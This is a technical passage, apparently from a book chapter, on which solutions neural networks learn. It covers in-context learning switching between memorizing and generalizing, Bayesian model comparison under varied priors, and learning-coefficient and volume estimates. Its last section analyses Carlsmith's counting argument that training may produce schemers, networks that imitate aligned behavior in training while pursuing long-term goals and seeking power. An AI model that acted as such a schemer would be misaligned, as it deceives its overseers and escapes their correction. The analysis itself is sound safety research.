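Ahuja and colleagues predicted which rule a transformer would end up with by comparing grammars. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, predicted how a transformer's answers change over most of training. Their formula weighs how well each candidate solution fits the data against the length of its description. Their result is the strongest quantitative success so far for the view that training works like a model comparison. However, they had to fit the strength of the simplicity penalty to the trained networks, and a small change in that strength can change the predictions a lot.

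### Two ways to solve three tasks

The experiments concern in-context learning, in which a network adapts to examples in its input without changing its weights. The researchers draw D tasks at random from a broad distribution and build every training sequence from these tasks. They call D the task diversity.

A network can predict the next item of a sequence in two ways. The memorizing predictor stores all D tasks and averages their predictions, weighting each task by its probability given the sequence so far. The generalizing predictor does not use those D tasks and allows for any task in the broad distribution. Both are exact Bayesian methods with different priors over tasks.

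| Setting | One task | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | an urn with fixed proportions of 8 to 16 types of ball | compares the balls so far with every stored urn | counts each type of ball and adds one to each count |
| Linear regression | a set of weights that turns inputs into a noisy output | compares the examples so far with every stored set of weights | fits new weights by least squares, with a penalty on large ones |
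| Classification | an item with a label of 0 or 1 | looks for the item among the stored ones | looks for the item earlier in the sequence and copies its label |

Suppose a network was trained on only two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and now sees 60 red and 40 blue balls from a new urn. The memorizing predictor assigns nearly all its probability to the first urn, so it gives the next ball an 80% chance of being red. The generalizing predictor gives it a chance of 61/102, or about 60%. On the two training urns, though, the memorizing predictor is more accurate, because a few balls are enough to tell them apart.

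Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers with task diversities from 4 to 4,096. With few tasks, the networks' answers came to match the memorizing predictor, and with many tasks they matched the generalizing one. At intermediate diversities, the networks first generalized and later memorized, which researchers call transient generalization. The memorizing predictor nearly always has the lower training loss, so it isn't obvious why a network would learn the generalizing one first.

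### The log odds, term by term

Wurgaft and colleagues treat the memorizing predictor M and the generalizing predictor G as two hypotheses. After N training steps, the logarithm of the posterior odds for M is

γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK^β

The first term is the log Bayes factor and the second comes from the prior. The network's predicted answer is the average of the two predictors' answers, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The model is called hierarchical because each hypothesis is itself a Bayesian predictor.

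- ΔL is the loss of G minus the loss of M on sequences from the training tasks. It shrinks as D grows, because a long enough list of tasks resembles the broad distribution.
- N^(1−α) describes how evidence builds up. An ideal Bayesian learner would gain evidence in proportion to N, but a network learns less from each further step. The team assumes that its loss approaches a floor in proportion to N^(−α), and adding up these reductions gives N^(1−α). If α is 0.5, four times as many steps provide twice as much evidence.
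- γ is a constant that sets the scale of the evidence.
- ΔK^β is shorthand for ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β), where K_M and K_G are the description lengths of the two predictors in bits. The prior probability of a predictor is proportional to 2^(−K^β), which is the universal prior if β is 1. K_M grows with D because the description of M includes the list of tasks.

Early in training there is little evidence, so the shorter description wins and the network generalizes. Later the evidence outweighs the penalty and the network memorizes. The switch comes when the two terms are equal, at

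N* = (ΔK^β / (γΔL))^(1/(1−α))

More tasks make the penalty larger and ΔL smaller, and the exponent magnifies both effects. The formula therefore predicts that the switching time grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. If ΔL approaches zero, the predicted switching time goes to infinity.

The derivation defines γ as a constant divided by a predictor's loss. That loss differs between M and G and changes with D, but the final formula uses the same γ for both predictors and all values of D.

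### How well the formula fits

The team fitted α, β and γ separately for each of 72 maps. A map covers 11 training runs with different task diversities but the same network width, sequence length and number of dimensions. The team fitted the formula on 80% of the combinations of N and D and tested it on the other 20%. In regression, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions. The average rank correlation for balls and urns was also 0.97, and average agreement in classification was 0.92. An earlier method that fitted the weights of the predictors separately at every point would have needed over 900 numbers for many of these maps, instead of three.

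An R² of 0.97 is weaker evidence where the two predictors give nearly the same answers, because any weighting of them would fit. A better test is whether the formula gets the weighting right. The team measured where each network fell between the two predictors, from 0 (generalizing) to 1 (memorizing), and these positions had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the posterior probability of M. The team did not fit the formula to these positions, but calculated them from the same kind of network output as it used for the fit.

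The switching time also grew as predicted, with some exceptions. In the balls-and-urns setting, the team trained for 2 million steps with 256 tasks and for 10 million steps with 512 tasks. The switching time did grow faster than the number of tasks, but the last two switches came later than predicted.

Networks trained at a constant learning rate often stopped partway to memorizing, although the formula predicts that they memorize fully. Lowering the rate during training sometimes fixed this. In regression, it worked when the learning rate rose to its full value over the first 500 steps, but not when the rise took 5,000 steps. The formula doesn't explain this difference.

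The formula also doesn't cover the start of training, when a network resembles neither predictor. The researchers chose a cutoff by judgment and excluded training steps where even the best mixture of M and G described the network poorly. Excluding these steps is reasonable, but it means the good fit applies only where the two predictors already describe the network.

To check the form of the equation, they removed each fitted number in turn, and every removal made the fit worse. Without α, the predicted networks memorized far too quickly, and without β, the penalty on complexity was much too strong. With these description lengths, the plain universal prior therefore does not describe the transformers, and the equation's good fit depends on weakening that prior by a fitted amount.

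### What the penalty measures

To estimate K, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor as a Python program, removed the comments, added any stored tables, compressed the result with four standard methods and kept the smallest size. They didn't count the code of PyTorch, the library the programs call, so an operation such as inverting a matrix adds only the few characters needed to call it. The estimate therefore depends on the choice of language, as discussed earlier, and the team notes that some of these operations may be harder than others for a transformer.

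In three classification conditions, the two programs had about the same compressed size when there were few tasks, but the transformers clearly tended to memorize, as if the generalizing program, which copies a label from the context, were more complex. The researchers multiplied that program's size by 5, which gave a good fit. If both programs take 1,000 bits and β is 0.5, this correction changes the prior odds from even to about 600 billion to 1 in favor of memorizing.

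The penalty also depends on the network. Transformers with wider layers memorized more, but the compressed size of a Python program doesn't change with network width. The fit could therefore capture the effect only through its other parameters, and β fell exponentially as width increased. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that the simplicity penalty is weaker in larger models. Equivalently, β absorbs whatever the compressed size misses about a particular architecture. They describe as a crucial limitation their assumption that program length has a simple relation to how difficult a predictor is to implement in a transformer.

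An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on β. Suppose that the memorizing program takes 8,000 bits, the generalizing program takes 1,000, and α is 0.5. Choose γΔL so that the switch comes at 10,000 steps when β is 0.5, and then change only β:

| β | Penalty on memorizing (nats) | Predicted switch (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 14 | 1,300 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 10,000 |
| 0.6 | 109 | 73,000 |
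| 1 | 4,852 | 147 million |

Raising β from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the number of steps before the switch by about seven. With β above about 0.62, the network would still be generalizing at the end of a 100,000-step run. If the other exponent, α, were 0.8 instead of 0.5, raising β from 0.5 to 0.6 would multiply the number of steps before the switch by about 146.

This sensitivity can go unnoticed when the fit is good, because an error in γ can offset an error in β. If β is 0.6 and γ is 2.7 times as large, the predicted switch returns to 10,000 steps, though it is sharper. Suppose more tasks double the memorizing program to 16,000 bits while ΔL stays the same. The predicted switch is then at 27,000 steps with β = 0.5 and 30,000 steps with β = 0.6 and the larger γ, which would be hard to tell apart. At 8 million bits, the predictions are 23 million and 78 million steps. The real maps cover a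 thousandfold range of task diversity, so they constrain β better than a single switch would, but errors of this kind still grow outside the fitted range.

### Other explanations of the same switch

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, explain transient generalization in the regression task with the learning coefficient λ. With ΔL defined as before and Δλ as the λ of the memorizing solution minus that of the generalizing one, their log odds for memorizing after n examples are

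nΔL − Δλ log n

This formula has the same structure as Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, but its penalty grows slowly with the data and its evidence grows in proportion to n. If ΔL is 0.001 and Δλ is 10, the switch comes after about 117,000 examples. Doubling Δλ delays the switch by a factor of 2.1, while doubling the penalty in their formula delays it by a factor of 4 when α is 0.5. The two accounts therefore predict different timing, although both predict that the simpler solution comes first.

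Researchers measure λ on the network itself, so they don't need a separate exponent to correct for the architecture. Carroll and colleagues found that λ for memorizing networks rose with the number of tasks and overtook λ for generalizing networks at about the diversity where transient generalization began, as their account requires. But the estimates unexpectedly stopped rising above 32 tasks, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on more tasks may have memorized incompletely. They also assume that the lower-order terms of the free energy cancel, and they present their account as qualitative, without predicting switching times.

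Their formula implies that networks always memorize eventually, but their networks with 362 or more tasks never stopped generalizing. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether the networks lacked capacity, needed more training or did not follow the Bayesian pattern. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even at high task diversities their networks slowly moved closer to memorizing relative to generalizing, which favors the explanation that the networks needed more training.

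Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence for the first. They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one, and traced the circuits behind each behavior. As the number of chains approached an upper limit, the period of generalization grew as the inverse square of the remaining distance, so halving the distance quadrupled the period. They propose that above the limit the network cannot reliably store and retrieve the chains, and generalizes indefinitely. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, by contrast, the period becomes infinite only if ΔL is zero. Gibson and colleagues also identify a lower limit, below which the network never reaches the best generalizing solution, and attribute it to a race between circuits that form at different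 speeds.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) studies kernel regression, a simpler method that combines fixed features of the input. Kernel regression first learns the average training task, then a term that roughly amounts to the generalizing solution, and finally the finer terms that depend on the particular training tasks. In this account, the generalizing solution is an unfinished version of the memorizing one, and the two do not compete.

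Turnbull and Simon tested the idea by training transformers on sets of 256 tasks that differed mainly in kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. The transformers memorized an ordinary random set, took longer to memorize one with 30% of the usual excess kurtosis, and generalized throughout training on one with none. Turnbull and Simon report that the small differences in the memorizing predictor's error don't explain the timing. A list of 256 tasks should also compress to about the same size whether its excess kurtosis is small or zero, so it isn't obvious how the penalty formula could predict this result.

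Treating the two solutions as separate hypotheses may also be too simple. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the two strategies share parts of their circuits, so learning one can help the network learn the other even though they compete, and that the final strategy in its experiments is a hybrid. If two solutions share parts, how hard one is to learn depends on whether the network has already learned the other, and a fixed description length for each can't account for this dependence.

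All these accounts predict that a network generalizes first and memorizes later, so observing that order doesn't show that a preference for short descriptions is the cause. Experiments like the one with kurtosis are more informative because the accounts predict different outcomes for them.

### Model selection within a prompt

A trained transformer can also compare hypotheses while it reads a prompt, with its weights fixed. This is easier to check because the experimenter chooses how often each kind of task appears in training. These frequencies are the prior, so the correct Bayesian answer can be calculated from them without fitting a simplicity penalty.

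Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained transformers on equal proportions of simple Markov chains, where the next symbol depends only on the last one, and complex chains, where it depends on the last three. Every simple chain is a special case of a complex chain, so the complex hypothesis can always fit the prompt. When the prompt came from a new simple chain, the transformers still used the statistics of pairs of symbols, and they switched to groups of four when the prompt required it. The team attributes this to the Occam factor, which penalizes the complex hypothesis for its extra free probabilities. With three symbols, a simple chain has 6 free probabilities and a complex one has 54.

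GPT-4 also followed the simpler rule when the examples fitted both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three other bits". Nobody knows the prior that its training data implied for these rules, so there is no exact answer to compare its behavior with.

In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) measured how close transformers come to the exact answer. In one test, a hidden function on the numbers 0 to 15 was equally likely to be a rotation, which adds a fixed number and wraps around, or an arbitrary one-to-one function. There are 16 rotations and about 2 × 10^13 one-to-one functions. The first example doesn't distinguish the two hypotheses, because both give each output a probability of 1/16. A rotation then predicts the second output with certainty, while an arbitrary function gives it a probability of 1/15. If the second output fits, the Bayes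 factor for a rotation is 15. A third fitting example multiplies it by 14, to 210, and a fourth by 13, to 2,730.

A small transformer learned to make this comparison with an average error of 0.12 bits in the uncertainty of its predictions. The error was 0.01 bits when the special functions were their own inverses. The transformer could also compare two classes when neither contained the other, so it had learned more than just to choose the smaller class.

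The exact Bayesian answer does not depend on what the symbols are called. When Dalal and colleagues renamed the numbers in every sequence and put a key at the start, the transformer failed completely on rotations, as did a network 112 times as large. The transformer succeeded on rotations when the new names stayed the same across sequences. Even when the names changed, it succeeded on functions that undo themselves, since checking that property requires no arithmetic. Whether a transformer acts like a Bayesian therefore depends on how the designer encodes the problem.

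### Predicting a new setting

An exact benchmark can predict loss outside the training conditions. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained transformers on sequences in which each symbol stood for a pair of values, and each value followed its own Markov chain. They then shuffled the symbols so that the two values no longer changed independently. They calculated from the training distribution alone that a Bayesian learner would keep losing 2.237 bits per symbol however long the sequence was. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer lost 2.309 bits and the Bayesian predictor lost 2.299 on the same sequences. In another test, both chains changed partway through, and the extra loss was predicted to be 0.345 bits and measured at 0.350.

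These predictions use no parameters fitted to the transformer's answers, but they do require a transformer that has learned the structure of its training data. When the assignment of symbols to pairs varied from sequence to sequence, two-layer networks still lost more than 0.13 bits per symbol after 1,024 symbols, compared with 0.038 for the Bayesian predictor. Eight-layer networks with more training reached 0.040.

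Once some runs have fixed α, β and γ, Wurgaft and colleagues' formula can interpolate to other step counts and task diversities for the same kind of network, and to some extent extrapolate beyond them. It can't predict when a network of a new width will switch, because β changes with width. A stricter test would estimate the trend in β from narrow networks and use it to predict when a wider one will switch, before training it. The fit also covers only sequences from the training tasks. Memorizing and generalizing differ most on new tasks, which the team lists as a next step.

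The formula is even harder to apply to the coin game. "Move right" and "reach the coin" do equally well on the training levels, so ΔL is zero and only the penalty distinguishes them, however long training lasts. With the earlier description lengths of 40 and 50 bits, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 reduces the odds in favor of "move right" from 1,024 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1. Because the formula predicts no switch between the two mechanisms, a researcher could not estimate β from when a switch occurs and would have to use an estimate from another task.

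## Designing and reporting a robustness test

Even without a formula that predicts which mechanism a network will learn, researchers can test a claim about it by varying the assumptions and recording where the favored mechanism changes. A good test has five steps:

1. Name the mechanisms and list inputs on which they give different outputs.
2. Before training anything, write down how to classify a network: which of those inputs to use, when to stop training, and what to do with networks that follow neither mechanism.
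3. Choose a range for each assumption and give a reason for it.
4. Compute the comparison, or train networks, across those ranges, varying the assumptions together as well as one at a time.
5. Report the flip points and the share of each range that lies on either side.

Without the second step, a researcher's choice of criterion can determine the result. One of Lakkapragada's trends, for example, changed direction depending on whether the method for finding transitions smoothed the training curves first. Some of the networks that Qin and colleagues trained to form questions kept switching between rules, so choosing the stopping point afterwards also determines which rule the researcher reports.

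The range of variations to test depends on the claim. A claim about neural networks in general should hold for any initialization practitioners use, while a claim about one company's training recipe only has to hold for the variations that recipe allows.

### The coin game in one dimension

Levine's one-dimensional coin game is small enough to work through by hand for linear policies. The policy learns to imitate optimal play using the logistic loss, a standard loss for choices between two options. The coin is placed randomly in a fraction ε of the training levels and at the right end in the rest. Levine asks how often, over random initializations, the trained policy moves right on a level where doing so conflicts with reaching the coin.

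Suppose the track has positions 0 to 10, the coin is always at 10 in training (so ε = 0), and the agent can be anywhere from 0 to 9. The agent should then always move right. A linear policy multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and moves right if the score is positive.

Many choices of weights give every training example a positive score. The logistic loss keeps falling as the scores grow, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights. Their direction approaches the one with the largest margin, which makes the lowest training score as high as possible for weights of a given overall size. Only the encoded examples determine that direction, so in the limit the starting weights make no difference. The encoding makes a large one:

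| Inputs to the policy | Score in the limit (up to a constant factor) | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of agent and coin, counted from the left end | coin's position | moves right wherever the coin is, except at 0 |
| The same positions, counted from the middle | coin's position | moves toward the half of the track with the coin |
| Steps to the coin (negative if it is to the left) and the constant 1 | steps + 1 | goes to the coin, unless it is just one step to the left |
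| Steps to the coin and the constant 3 | steps + 9 | moves right, unless the coin is more than 9 steps to the left |

The policy in the second row follows neither mechanism. With the agent at 9, it goes left, toward a coin at 4, but goes right, away from a coin at 7. A researcher who tested only the first of these levels would misclassify it as a coin-seeker.

In the last two rows, the policy receives the same information and only the size of the constant input differs. If the constant is b, the score in the limit is proportional to steps + b². When the coin is five steps to the left, the policy therefore flips from "reach the coin" to "move right" at b = √5, or about 2.24. If any b from 1 to 10 seems reasonable, the policy follows "reach the coin" on 14% of that range on an ordinary scale and 35% on a logarithmic one. The flip point is the same on both scales but the share is not, so a report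 that gives the share should name the scale.

The theorem describes the limit of endless training, which the weights approach slowly because the gradient shrinks as the scores grow. When b = 3 and the coin is again five steps to the left, the limiting policy moves right. But if gradient descent on the average loss starts with both weights at zero and uses a step size of 0.01, the policy goes to the coin for roughly the first 4.8 million training steps, by numerical calculation. If training starts with a weight of 1 on the constant input, the policy moves right throughout training. So the initialization affects the outcome of runs shorter than a few million training steps.

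The result is also sensitive to changes in ε. Suppose the policy receives the number of steps and a constant as inputs. Adding one training level where the coin is one step to the agent's left makes the limiting score proportional to the number of steps alone, so the agent always goes to the coin, whatever the value of the constant.

Levine notes that the standard theories of infinitely wide networks agree with the linear result where their convergence assumptions hold. The question is still open for networks of finite width, and for now the way to answer it is to train many of them and count how many learn each mechanism.

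### Recomputing a Bayes factor under other priors

When a claim rests on a calculated Bayes factor, the analyst can vary the prior without training any networks. The earlier test of a mean, with 50 measurements and z = 2, illustrates the main methods for doing this. The hypothesis favored by its Bayes factor changes at a prior width of about 0.99.

One method is to find the most extreme Bayes factor that any prior in some class can give. For this test, the limits on the evidence for an effect are:

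| Priors allowed under the alternative | Lowest Bayes factor (null over alternative) | Best odds for an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.14 | 7.4 to 1 |
| Symmetric around zero | 0.27 | 3.7 to 1 |
| Symmetric, with a single peak at zero | 0.38 | 2.6 to 1 |
| Normal, centered on zero | 0.45 | 2.2 to 1 |

With any symmetric prior that has a single peak at zero, these data give odds of at most 2.6 to 1 for an effect, so the evidence for an effect is weak whatever the prior's width. These bounds take almost no computation, but they limit only the evidence against the null. The evidence for the null has no limit unless the analyst also restricts how wide the prior can be. Hu and McEwen (2026), in *Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison*, say that formal methods covering whole classes of priors do not extend to Bayes factors. That claim is too strong for a test with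 one unknown parameter, but such bounds are much harder to find for models with many parameters.

Fractional and intrinsic Bayes factors let part of the data set the prior. Mattei explains the idea: start from a very vague prior, update it on a subset of the data, and use the result as the prior for the rest. The intrinsic version repeats this for many small subsets and averages the results, so it needs a separate calculation for each. The fractional version needs only one, because it raises the likelihood to a small power b instead of choosing a subset. For the test of a mean with a flat prior, it gives

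BF01 = (1/√b) × exp(−(1 − b)z²/2)

The Bayes factor is 1.00 with b = 1/50, the equivalent of one measurement, and 0.52 with b = 1/10, the equivalent of five. The analyst now has to choose b instead of a width, and the smallest natural choice, 1/50, happens to lie almost exactly at the flip point.

Power-scaling raises the prior density to a power α and rescales it so that the total probability is one. For a normal prior, this divides the width by √α. An analyst who started with a width of 0.8 would see the conclusion flip when α falls to about 0.65, a modest change. Power-scaling takes little compute because the analyst can reweight samples from the original posterior instead of drawing new ones. But it leaves a flat prior on an interval unchanged, because any power of a constant is a constant, so it can't show that the answer depends on the length of the interval.

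Hu and McEwen's method reuses samples from the posterior under one prior for any new prior that isn't too far from the old one. It weights each sample by the ratio of the new prior density to the old, then resamples in proportion to those weights. To get the marginal likelihood, it fits a smooth density to the samples, divides that density by the likelihood times the prior at each sample, and averages the results. This average estimates one over the marginal likelihood.

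They tried this on a cosmological model with a parameter r, the strength of gravitational waves in the early universe relative to variations in density. The first prior was uniform in the logarithm of r, from 10^−10 to 1, and the second was uniform in r itself, from 0 to 1. Full runs gave log marginal likelihoods of −1432.75 for the first prior and −1435.57 for the second, so changing the prior lowered the marginal likelihood by a factor of about 17. The shortcut gave −1435.43 for the second prior in under an hour on one processor core, compared with more than 1,000 core-hours for a full run.

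When a new prior is too different from the original, a few samples carry most of the weight, the method's Pareto-k̂ statistic rises above 0.7, and the analyst has to do a full run. In a test with ten parameters, the method worked until the new prior became narrower than the likelihood, and the statistic flagged the failure. It is therefore sensible to do the original run under the widest prior in the range, so that its samples cover the others.

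This kind of reweighting will not work when applied to all the weights of a large network. Suppose the prior on a million weights is normal and the data do not constrain most of them. Changing the prior width by 1% would make the samples' log importance weights vary with a standard deviation of about 14 nats, so a handful of samples would outweigh all the others.

Predictive scores don't use the marginal likelihood. They measure how well a model predicts data it was not fitted to, which depends much less on the width of the prior. In the test of a mean, cross-validation scores the model with an effect about 1 nat higher under any wide prior. The better fit adds z²/2 = 2 nats, and the penalty for fitting one parameter subtracts about 1. This penalty does not grow with the sample size, so when the null is true, the alternative still scores higher whenever |z| > 1.41, which happens in 16% of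 samples.

When comparing mechanisms, the choice of test data matters more than the formula, because only the inputs from the first step of the procedure can distinguish two mechanisms that agree on the training levels.

### Measuring the learning coefficient

Researchers can estimate a trained network's learning coefficient λ or the volume of similar weights around it. Both estimates need only a few trained networks, but the estimation settings can affect the result as much as the network does.

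λ depends on what generated the data. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models*, simulated a three-parameter mixture of two normal distributions. λ was 3/2, as in an ordinary three-parameter model, when the data came from two distributions, and 3/4 when they came from one. With 1,000 observations, the difference in penalty is about 5 nats, or a factor of almost 180. An analyst who doesn't know which case applies doesn't know which penalty to use, and estimating the distribution first doesn't solve the problem because λ jumps between the two values. Drton and Plummer therefore average the penalties in a way that depends on the data.

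The usual method of estimating λ holds its samples near the trained weights with a tether of strength γ. When Cullen and colleagues trained one network and changed only the sampler's settings, the estimates of λ varied by orders of magnitude. They conclude that researchers must keep these settings constant when comparing networks. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adds that the estimates should use the same loss function even if the networks had different training settings.

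Constant settings are necessary, but they are not sufficient. Near an ordinary minimum, each direction in weight space adds

½ × c / (c + γ)

to the estimate, where c is the curvature of the loss in that direction multiplied by nβ (the number of examples times the sampler's factor β). The correct contribution is ½, so the tether hides any direction with c well below γ. Suppose network A has 100 curved directions with c = 1,000, and network B has 160 with c = 10. The true coefficients are 50 and 80, so A is simpler.

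| Tether strength γ | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Simpler network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 73 | A |
| 6.1 | 50 | 50 | neither |
| 100 | 45 | 7 | B |

The ranking reverses even though both networks have the same settings in every row. It also reverses at a certain tether strength, so researchers should report estimates at several values. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) recommends something similar, because the size of the region sampled determines the scale that the estimate describes. Running the sampler for longer only checks whether the estimate at that scale is stable.

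The tether probably also explains why Lakkapragada's estimates of λ for polynomial regression were lower than the expected value, which is about half the number of coefficients. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, x^20 is less than one millionth, so changing its coefficient hardly affects the loss, and the tether makes the estimate miss that direction. For the highest degrees, there were also more coefficients than data points. Lakkapragada suggests instead that different coefficients can give the same function on a limited interval, but two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval. Estimates for a low-rank linear network followed the right curve as the rank increased, but were about 13% too low.

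Checks of this kind are possible only where the exact answer is known. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) built a set of them from deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, because λ has an exact formula for these networks. They compared five samplers, and the most accurate was one that rescales the step for each weight. They also explain that existing proofs of convergence for such samplers don't cover deep linear networks with more than one layer, because the gradient grows faster in these networks than the proofs allow.

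For other networks, researchers mostly choose the settings by trial and error. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) tried combinations until one gave healthy-looking samples at every selected checkpoint, and left the robustness of this method to future work. This is acceptable for following one network through training, but it only weakly supports a claim that one mechanism has a smaller λ than another, unless the ranking also holds at other plausible settings.

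### Measuring the volume around a network

Scherlis and Belrose estimate volume by measuring how far the trained weights can move in random directions before the network's output probabilities change by a set amount, usually 0.01 nats on average. For N weights, the volume is proportional to the average of the Nth power of this distance. They estimate that a random draw has about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing this close to Pythia 31M, a small language model.

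The average is correct in principle, but in practice it comes out far too small because a few very long directions contribute most of the volume and random sampling almost never finds them. For example, an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions that extends a distance of 1 from its center along half the axes and 10 along the other half has 10^500 times the volume of a ball of radius 1. A typical random direction reaches the edge at a distance of about 1.4, which gives an estimate of only about 10^148 times.

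Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling more often along directions likely to be long, which they identify from records the Adam optimizer already keeps. Since the method is very unlikely to overestimate, they treat larger estimates as more accurate.

Comparing two mechanisms requires the ratio of their volumes, which two lower limits do not determine. A 1% error in the exponent for Pythia would change the estimated volume by 3.6 million orders of magnitude, whereas a dispute about simplicity may depend on a difference of 10 bits, or three orders of magnitude. The method could still detect differences as large as those Scherlis and Belrose found between networks that generalize and networks trained to do badly on certain images.

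Even that ranking depended on when they measured. The badly generalizing network had the larger volume for much of training, and the order reversed only after about 30,000 steps. At a cutoff of one millionth of a nat, its estimated volume collapsed because the search had reached the limits of the computer's precision. A careful report would therefore give the ranking at several cutoffs and checkpoints.

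The method also counts only weights it can reach in a straight line without leaving the region. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* illustrates how this misses parts of a curved region. It also points out that multiplying one layer by a constant and dividing the next by the same constant leaves the network's function unchanged but may change the measured volume, so two networks with the same mechanism could get different volumes.

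### Counting training runs

Researchers can count how many training runs end in each mechanism without a theory of how training relates to volume or to a posterior. The main requirement is computing time. Lakkapragada's 500 tiny networks took more than seven days to train on ordinary processors. Of these, 168 grokked, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 38% for the true rate of grokking.

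Most studies have far fewer runs per setting. Suppose a team varies the initialization scale, the architecture and the optimizer, and trains 20 networks with different random seeds for each combination, or cell. If 14 of the 20 networks in one cell learn "move right", the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate runs from about 0.48 to 0.85, which includes an even split. (The Wilson interval works better for small samples than the textbook formula.) With 15 of 20, the interval is 0.53 to 0.89 and just excludes an even split. Even if all 20 agree, the other mechanism could still appear in up to 14% of runs.

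Testing more cells also makes it more likely that at least one will show a lopsided split by chance. If the two mechanisms are equally likely in every cell, each cell has a 4% chance of a split of 15 to 5 or more extreme, and a grid of 12 cells has about a 40% chance of containing at least one such split. The team should therefore look for patterns across the grid before interpreting any single cell.

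Here is an invented grid with two settings for each choice and 160 runs in total. The numbers are runs, out of 20, that learned "move right":

| Initialization scale | Architecture A, SGD | Architecture A, Adam | Architecture B, SGD | Architecture B, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the standard | 16 | 14 | 6 | 5 |
| Twice the standard | 7 | 5 | 15 | 14 |

A main effect is the change that one choice makes, averaged over all the others. The main effect of initialization scale is zero, because 41 of 80 networks learned "move right" at each scale. But raising the scale lowers the share of networks that learn "move right" from 75% to 30% in architecture A, and raises it from 27.5% to 72.5% in architecture B. These changes cancel out in the average, so a report that gave only the main effect would wrongly imply that initialization doesn't matter.

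Two choices interact when the effect of one depends on the other. The size of the interaction is the difference between the effects of one choice under the two settings of the other. Here those effects are −45 and +45 percentage points, so the interaction is 90 points, with a margin of error of about 28. The optimizer has a main effect of 7.5 points, with a margin of about 15, so we can't tell from this grid whether it matters.

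Measuring an interaction as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many runs, because with the same runs its margin of error is twice as large. With 20 seeds in each of these eight cells, the team could miss an interaction smaller than about 30 points. "We found no interaction" is therefore a weak claim unless it comes with the margin of error.

Whether two effects differ can also depend on the scale we measure them on. A rise from 50% to 70% is larger in percentage points than a rise from 85% to 93%, but both multiply the odds by about 2.3. A reversal of direction, as in the invented grid, is an interaction on either scale. Reversals are the most important interactions for a robustness test, because no statement about the direction of initialization's effect then holds for both architectures.

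The team can estimate a flip point from the same counts. If the log odds change linearly with the logarithm of the scale, architecture A is evenly split between the mechanisms at about 1.1 times the standard scale, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.6. This interval includes the standard scale, so the grid doesn't show which mechanism architecture A favors there. Further runs would be most useful near the standard scale, especially because a smooth curve would be misleading if the networks switch sharply between mechanisms, as Zhong and colleagues found some networks do for modular addition.

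Some runs will not fit the training data, and the team needs to decide before it starts how to handle them. If 19 networks fit with one optimizer and 11 with another, a team that compares only those networks could mistake a difference in which runs succeed for a difference in what successful runs learn. The report should give the number of failures in every cell next to the count for each mechanism.

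## Judging the argument that training favors scheming

Throughout training, a network that schemes can behave exactly like one that shares its developers' goals. Ordinary training data therefore barely favor either hypothesis over the other (the Bayes factor is about 1), just as ordinary levels of the coin game barely favor "move right" or "reach the coin". Which network training is more likely to produce depends on the prior and on the path training takes. Some researchers conclude from this that scheming is the default outcome, and others conclude that it is extremely unlikely.

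### Counting goals

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith considers networks that pursue goals and understand that they are in training. Suppose the developers reward a network for collecting gold coins within an episode, which is one attempt at a task. Four kinds of network could earn a high reward:

- A training saint wants gold coins in the episode, which is exactly what the developers reward.
- A network with a misgeneralized goal wants something that almost always comes with the coins.
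- A reward-seeker wants the reward itself.
- A schemer wants something beyond the episode, such as paperclips over all time, and collects coins in order to gain power later.

The first three need fairly specific goals to earn a high reward. A schemer's goal could be paperclips, staples, happiness or almost anything else, provided that scheming is a good way to achieve it. In this sense schemers outnumber the other networks that earn a high reward, so other things being equal, training should produce a schemer.

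Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not accept it as it stands, because it assumes training is equally likely to produce any high-reward network. He compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. The chance that Bob ate Chinese food is 91% if each restaurant is equally likely, but 50% if each cuisine is.

The same choice matters for networks. If the four kinds of network are equally likely, the chance of a schemer is 25%. If instead all goals are equally likely, and there are 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal (a ratio Carlsmith makes up for illustration), a schemer is practically certain.

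Carlsmith points out that even this ratio might be easy to overcome. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel it, and a large training run may take more than a million. But these steps help only if something in training favors non-schemers, and the reward can't do so when both kinds of network earn the same amount.

Carlsmith is persuaded by a "hazy" version of the counting argument, which he describes as unprincipled and informal. In this version, many goals could lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training avoids it. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) includes a similar condition in its general form of the argument, where the larger group is more likely only if there is no strong reason to expect the smaller one.

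### The value of a simpler goal

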